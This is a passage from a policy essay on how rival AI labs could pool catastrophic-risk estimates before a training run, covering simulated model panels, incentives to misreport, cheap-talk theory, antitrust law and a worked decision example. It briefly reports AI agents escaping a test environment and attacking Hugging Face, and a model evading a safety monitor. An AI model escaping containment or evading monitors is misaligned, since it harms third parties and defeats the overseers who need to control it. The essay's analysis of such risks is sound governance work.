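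In the Opus panel, the only persona to read the question correctly started with an estimate of $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. The persona decided it was an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000. Lab D similarly abandoned its warning in the Delphi example after seeing the median. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and suggested the others had understood the question differently.

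The Opus personas didn't mention the $165,000 starting point in their written rationales, so the mediator couldn't explain the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz found the starting point only by reading the models' more detailed reasoning traces. After they clarified the question, every persona in both panels began within 6% of $550,000. Running a cheap simulated panel before a human one could therefore help a facilitator find ambiguous questions, even if no one trusts the simulated panel's estimates.

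### Five personas on one model

Averaging five estimates from a panel of language models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

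A rough calculation shows how little independence this leaves. If two estimators' errors each have variance s² and correlation r, the variance of the difference between them is 2s²(1 − r). If differences between personas are half as large as differences between models, their variance is a quarter as large, and so is 1 − r. Even if two models' errors were independent, the errors of two personas on one model would have a correlation of 0.75.

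With that correlation, averaging five personas reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.8, as much as 1.25 independent estimators would. Averaging one persona from each of two models reduces it to 0.5. If the models' errors correlate at 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.86 for five personas and 0.65 for two models. On these assumptions, two models do better than five personas unless the models make identical errors. The calculation assumes unbiased estimates and equally accurate models, and real models learn from much of the same text, so both figures are probably too favourable.

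Another test supports the conclusion that personas add little. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas on the malware questions. The panel's estimates changed by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates and by the disagreement between models, because the final spread within one panel is too narrow.

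## What rivalry between the labs changes

The experts and students in these studies had little to gain from a particular answer. Hanea and colleagues found that facilitated discussion helped forecasters, but left open whether it would help when members are motivated to "seek status or guard information". The labs' estimators would have both motives, because the group's figure could determine whether their employer trains its next model or waits, and much of their evidence is a trade secret.

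### Reasons to report low or high

A lab ready to start a training run gains from a low collective risk estimate, because waiting hurts its competitive position. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Two months later it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A lab that has fallen behind gains from a high estimate.

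The leading labs could all gain from high risk estimates if these led to rules that kept newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voiced a similar suspicion about AI companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model clears it.

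These motives can bias an estimate even if nobody lies. Suppose a team estimates a risk by multiplying ten factors, and a neutral expert's values would give 1%. If the team chooses slightly favourable values, each 15% lower than the expert's, its estimate will be about 0.2%. Each choice might look reasonable to the person who made it.

The pooling formula affects how far a lab can move the combined estimate with a false report. The table uses the original example's honest estimates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 3%.

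| What the labs report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All four report honestly | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Lab A reports 0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Lab D reports 10% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Lab C reports 0% | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| Lab B reports 10% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Labs C and D both report 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

A lab that exaggerates an already extreme estimate doesn't move the median, but a lab that jumps from one side of the group to the other does, as Lab C's report of 0% shows. Even then, the other three estimates limit how far the median can move, whereas a lab that reported 100% would add about 25 percentage points to the mean. Two labs with the same motive can remove most of this protection, because they make up half of the panel.

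Scoring the estimates afterwards would barely discourage false reports. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting is the squared difference between the probability a lab believes and the one it reports. If Lab D believes the risk is 3% and reports 0.1%, the penalty is 0.029², or about 0.0008. If Lab D had to pay $1 billion per point, the false report would cost it about $840,000 on average, probably far less than it could earn from an early launch.

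### Whether discussion exposes a false report

The experiments on Delphi and IDEA did not use commercial rivals, so the best guide is economic theory. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models a person who knows a fact and sends a message about it to someone else, who then makes a decision affecting both of them. Messages are free and nobody can check them.

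Suppose the group rates the danger of a run from 0 to 100 and initially considers every rating equally likely. One lab knows the true rating but wants the group to act as if it were 10 points lower. The group can't trust an exact report from the lab, because the lab would subtract 10 points, the group would add them back, and the lab would then subtract more.

The lab can credibly convey only whether the rating is above or below 70. The group assumes 35 if it hears "below" and 85 if it hears "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. At a true rating of 70, the lab wants the group to assume 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. The lab therefore prefers 35 when the rating is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

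The lab could credibly distinguish five ranges if it wanted a shift of only 2 points, but could convey nothing if it wanted a shift of 25 points or more. The model also always permits an outcome in which the group ignores the lab, so even a small conflict of interest can end useful conversation.

"Above" narrows the rating to a 30-point range, compared with 70 points for "below". A warning from a lab that wants to proceed is therefore more informative than a reassurance from it. If a lab wants delay, its reassurances are more informative than its warnings.

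The decision rule also affects how honestly people talk. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen studied committees that debate before they vote. They found that under a unanimity rule, members can share everything they know only if they all know that they want the same thing. Majority rule sometimes allows full sharing even when members are unsure of one another's preferences.

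A simplified version of the reasoning applies to the labs. If all four must agree before a run starts, the most cautious lab decides. The other three know that they are more eager than the lab they have to convince, so they all have a reason to play down bad news, which is another drawback of giving every lab a veto. Under majority rule, a lab might not know whether the lab with the deciding vote is more cautious or more eager than itself, and a slanted report could push the group further than the reporting lab wanted. But majority rule helps only if the labs are unsure of one another's preferences, and labs that follow each other's launch plans in the press probably know them fairly well.

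Both models concern claims that nobody can check, but a lab that can't alter a test report can only share it or withhold it. If everyone knows that Lab A ran a test and could share the result, silence suggests that the result was bad. Legitimate reasons for secrecy weaken this inference. Suppose a fifth of such tests turn out badly and labs hide every bad result, while trade secrets or legal advice prevent them from sharing half of the good ones. A withheld result is then bad only a third of the time. If legitimate secrecy blocked only a tenth of the good results, a withheld result would be bad 71% of the time.

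Discussion can also help a dishonest lab. In IDEA, every lab sees the others' first estimates before making its second. Suppose the limit for the original four labs is a median of 0.5%. Lab C sees that the median is 0.7% and calculates that lowering its own estimate from 1% to 0.5% would bring the median down to 0.45%. The change would look like an honest response to the discussion. If the estimates had stayed sealed, Lab C would have had to guess how far to lower its own. Discussion also gives Lab C a chance to persuade the other labs to lower their estimates.

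However, rivalry gives the labs a reason to check each other's evidence. If Lab A wants to start and Lab D wants to delay it, D will look for weaknesses in A's reassuring evidence and A will look for weaknesses in D's warning. This check fails if all four labs want the same result, or if they exchange only numbers and have no documents to examine. A facilitator should therefore worry most about a second round in which the labs change their estimates without exchanging evidence.

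### What the labs can lawfully share

Antitrust law is harder to set aside than secrecy, which labs can partly give up by choice. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI published its progress on perplexity even though the measure is competitively sensitive.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those that competitors make solely to restrict output. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output. The firm expects a court to look more favourably on companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

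For the four labs, exchanging risk estimates is probably safer legally than agreeing that everyone will stop if the median exceeds a certain level. But a pooled estimate that binds nobody leaves the most optimistic lab free to go ahead, which is the problem pooling was meant to solve. A government could avoid this by setting the stopping level itself and requiring the labs to supply the estimates.

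The closest official guidance on sharing evidence is about cybersecurity. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that AI developers could follow this model when sharing vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques. According to the analysis, discussing model capabilities, release timing, training investment and deployment conditions is riskier because these are closer to the decisions on which companies compete.

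The risk of a training run depends heavily on the topics that are riskier for labs to discuss. Lab D might be able to share a flaw it found in last year's model but not how much larger its next model will be. Its rivals would then understand the flaw but couldn't judge how dangerous the next run is.

US antitrust officials said repeatedly in 2026 that safety cooperation was possible, but they gave few details. According to AI Central, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and had issued no replacement months later. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In April he said he wanted America to be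 a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the antitrust division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Mondaq reports that former officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

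OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly agreed that no exemption was necessary, but many wanted official guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it tells a company how it would view a specific plan. Their request could cover the whole procedure, including the evidence file, the pooling formula and the stopping level.

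Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. The proposal would cover many of the test results the labs need to exchange but, as described, not an agreement to stop.

Guidance would not remove the legal risk either, because it binds only the agencies, and private plaintiffs can still sue. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint relies on Amodei's public call for coordinated pacing and other executives' endorsements of it. The court hasn't decided whether the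 companies agreed to this, but the case gives lawyers a reason to advise labs to stay silent, and a lab with bad results could use the legal risk as a respectable excuse for doing so.

### Why anonymous reasons identify their authors

Anonymity is weak with only four labs. Each lab recognises its own estimate, so every other estimate has only three possible sources, and a detailed rationale can quickly narrow them to one. Holland & Knight recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an anonymous rationale had described the escape before it became public, the other labs would have known that OpenAI wrote it as soon as the news broke.

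A facilitator could remove the identifying details from a lab's rationale and write only that "one lab saw many agents leave a test environment together". The other labs would then struggle to judge whether the same thing could happen with their own models, because the details that make a rationale easier to check also make its author easier to identify.

Anonymity also hides motives. A warning is more credible from a lab that wants to go ahead than from one that wants to delay its rivals, but readers of an anonymous warning can't tell which kind of lab wrote it. The facilitator could say whether each rationale goes against its author's commercial interest, which would help readers weigh it but might also identify the author. For four rivals, anonymity is probably more useful for the risk estimates than for the evidence behind them.

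### Neutral estimators, outside facilitators and a confidential file

Having other people make some or all of the estimates can reduce the effect of the labs' motives. Suppose three neutral estimators give 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.5%. The median of these and the four labs' honest estimates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 3% is 0.9%. If Labs C and D both report 0% instead, the median falls to 0.4%. Without the neutral estimators, the same two reports would cut the median from 0.7% to 0.05%.

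A stricter version would take only evidence from the labs and let the neutral estimators give all the probabilities. No lab could then move the result by changing its own estimate, but it could still choose what evidence to disclose, and the neutral estimators might know too little to notice what was missing. The labs could therefore also give estimates, which the facilitator would publish beside the neutral median but not include in it. A large gap would suggest that the labs knew something they hadn't shared, or that their interests had influenced their estimates.

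Few neutral people know enough to estimate the risks. Former lab employees may still hold shares, and technology companies often have stakes in the labs. Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could run the procedure, but estimators appointed by those three companies wouldn't be neutral.

Outside evaluators already test the labs' models, so they could act as facilitators and question the labs' reasoning in detail. But many depend on the companies for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that its need for access encourages cordial relations with AI companies, though it takes no payment from them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside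 the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools.

Lack of time is another weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days before the model's release but got only four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A facilitator with so little bargaining power could hardly insist on seeing a test result that a lab wanted to keep private.

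Signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and these auditors could check whether a lab had withheld relevant results. An auditor chosen by one lab might be reluctant to embarrass it, so a facilitator should be independent of all four labs. The labs could pay into a common fund in advance and hire the facilitator for a fixed term that no single lab could end early. The facilitator would also need an agreed minimum time to examine evidence before the estimates are due.

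A confidential evidence file would let the facilitator and neutral estimators read full test reports while the labs saw only summaries. For example, Lab D could submit a complete report, and a neutral expert could confirm that its result was about five times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. The other labs would learn that ratio and the general kind of test, but not the details of D's model. An expert who had read all the reports could also tell them whether two tests were independent. But the labs would have to trust the expert, since they couldn't look for mistakes themselves.

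The file could itself create a legal problem. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accused casino-hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500, the court considered three allegations important: the hotels gave current, nonpublic data to the same platform, knew their competitors did too, and largely followed its recommendations. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes from this and a similar case that such claims survive if an algorithm pools competitors' nonpublic information.

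Four labs that put nonpublic evidence in one file and then all follow the resulting figure would be doing something similar in form to these cases, though only by analogy, since the cases concern prices. The file should therefore contain test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards, and leave out prices, customers and launch dates. If the size of a planned run is essential to judging its risk, the lab could give it only to the neutral estimators. Embedded evaluators raise fewer antitrust problems because, as Holland & Knight notes, they don't require competitors to coordinate, but their findings would still have to go into the file to inform a joint estimate.

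### A run that crosses the limit

Suppose Lab A is ready to start a large training run and the other three labs are several months behind. All four estimate the chance that the run will cause a catastrophe. They have agreed that Lab A will delay the run if the median of their second estimates is above 3.5%, and that each lab will record its reason for any change to its estimate. Antitrust lawyers have approved the arrangement, though in reality getting their approval might be the hardest step.

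The labs' first estimates are 0.5%, 2%, 4% and 15%. After a discussion, the labs privately make second estimates. The last column of the table counts a change only if the lab cited evidence that was new to it.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Reason in the log | Counting only changes with new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.5% | 2% | Another lab's model evaded a monitor that A also uses | 2% |
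| Lab B | 2% | 3% | None | 2% |
| Lab C | 4% | 5% | None | 4% |
| Lab D | 15% | 12% | A has fixed a weakness that D had assumed was still there | 12% |
| Median | 3% | 4% | | 3% |
| Mean | 5.4% | 5.5% | | 5.0% |

The median has risen from 3% to 4%, past the agreed limit. If only the changes by Labs A and D count, it stays at 3%. The median therefore passes the limit only because of two unexplained increases of one percentage point each. Either increase alone would put the median at 3.5%, which is not above the limit.

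It is impossible to tell from the estimates alone why the labs revised them. If all four labs had learned nothing and simply moved a third of the way towards the mean of the first estimates, their second estimates would have been 2.1%, 3.1%, 4.5% and 11.8%, almost the same as the real ones, with a median of 3.8%. Convergence without evidence could therefore have pushed the median past the limit, because Lab D's first estimate of 15% put the mean well above the median.

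The labs' commercial interests are another reason to question Labs B and C about their revisions. Lab A raised its estimate although it wants to start, and Lab D lowered its own although it would benefit from a delay. Both gave evidence. Labs B and C revised theirs in the direction that would delay a competitor, and gave no evidence. That doesn't prove bad faith, since they may have found Lab A's new evidence persuasive and forgotten to record that, or noticed an error in their own calculations.

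Even the explained changes need checking. Lab A's estimated odds of catastrophe have risen about fourfold, which is justified only if the evidence about the monitor is about four times as likely if the run is dangerous as if it is safe. If the facilitator's expert thinks it is only twice as likely, Lab A's second estimate should be about 1%. That correction would not change the median here, but it might in another case.

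The group could apply the agreed rule and make Lab A wait because 4% is more than 3.5%. This is simple, and the labs chose the rule before they knew whom it would hurt. But it would let any two labs block a rival by raising their estimates slightly without giving a reason. The group could instead accept the evidence-only median of 3% and let the run start. Lab A would then benefit from an adjustment that the group made only after seeing the result, and Lab B or C might have had a good reason that the facilitator never heard.

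The run should wait briefly while the facilitator questions Labs B and C, because nobody can reverse a mistaken start, while a mistaken two-week delay would only cost Lab A money. The labs should write this step into the rule beforehand, with a deadline and a list of acceptable reasons: new evidence, a corrected error, a better understanding of the question, or an argument that changed how the lab read old evidence. "The other estimates were higher" would not count on its own, because the pool already includes those estimates.

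If both labs give acceptable reasons, the median of 4% stands and the run waits until new evidence or better safeguards justify another round. If neither does, their first estimates count, the median is 3%, and the run can start. If only one does, the median is 3.5% and the rule narrowly allows the run. A margin this small is a reason to ask the neutral estimators for their own figure before starting.

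The same test should apply when unexplained changes lower the median. If the first median was 4% and two unexplained reductions brought it down to 3%, the run should still wait for an explanation. Otherwise, a lab eager to start could get permission by persuading others to lower their estimates without evidence. Whether the unexplained changes raise or lower the median, a run should start immediately only if the median is at or below the limit both with and without them.

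A determined lab could invent a reason when the facilitator asked for one. Inventing a test report would be harder, and the expert could check whether an argument justified the size of the change. Questioning only the labs that changed their estimates is also somewhat unfair. Lab B's original 2% might be no better supported than its later 3%, so the log should contain reasons for the first estimates too. Otherwise, a lab could avoid scrutiny by giving a distorted figure at the start and never changing it.

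### What to publish

If the group published only the final median, readers would learn that the estimated risk was 4%, which was above the limit. They would need the second estimates to see that the labs ranged from 2% to 12%, the first estimates to see that they had started between 0.5% and 15%, and the log to see that the decision depended on two unexplained changes. A regulator who had all of this could recalculate the result with another formula. With the mean, for example, the run's estimated risk would have exceeded 3.5% in both rounds.

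The log also discourages estimators from changing their estimates just to match the others, because someone who has to write "I moved because the others were higher" may decide not to move. The experts in SaferAI's ransomware study rarely mentioned being influenced by other estimates in their rationales, so the log should have a separate field for what prompted each change.

Publishing the labs' names beside their estimates would let outsiders look for bias without waiting for a catastrophe. They could compare each lab's estimates for ten of its own runs with those of neutral estimators. If the lab's estimate was equally likely to be above or below the neutral figure on each run, the chance of it being below on at least nine of the ten would be about 1%. A lab may give lower estimates because it knows about safeguards that outsiders haven't seen, but this explanation would be less plausible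 if it also gave unusually high estimates for its rivals' runs.

Naming the labs also has drawbacks, because a lab that expects headlines, lawsuits or new regulation after admitting to a 15% risk may report a lower figure. The labs could publish unnamed estimates on the day of the decision and named ones after a fixed delay. The public log would give the size of each change and the kind of reason for it, while the facilitator and any responsible regulator would keep the full version with the supporting documents. Some labs would still guess who had written what, but outsiders could at least check whether a decision to start or wait rested on evidence.
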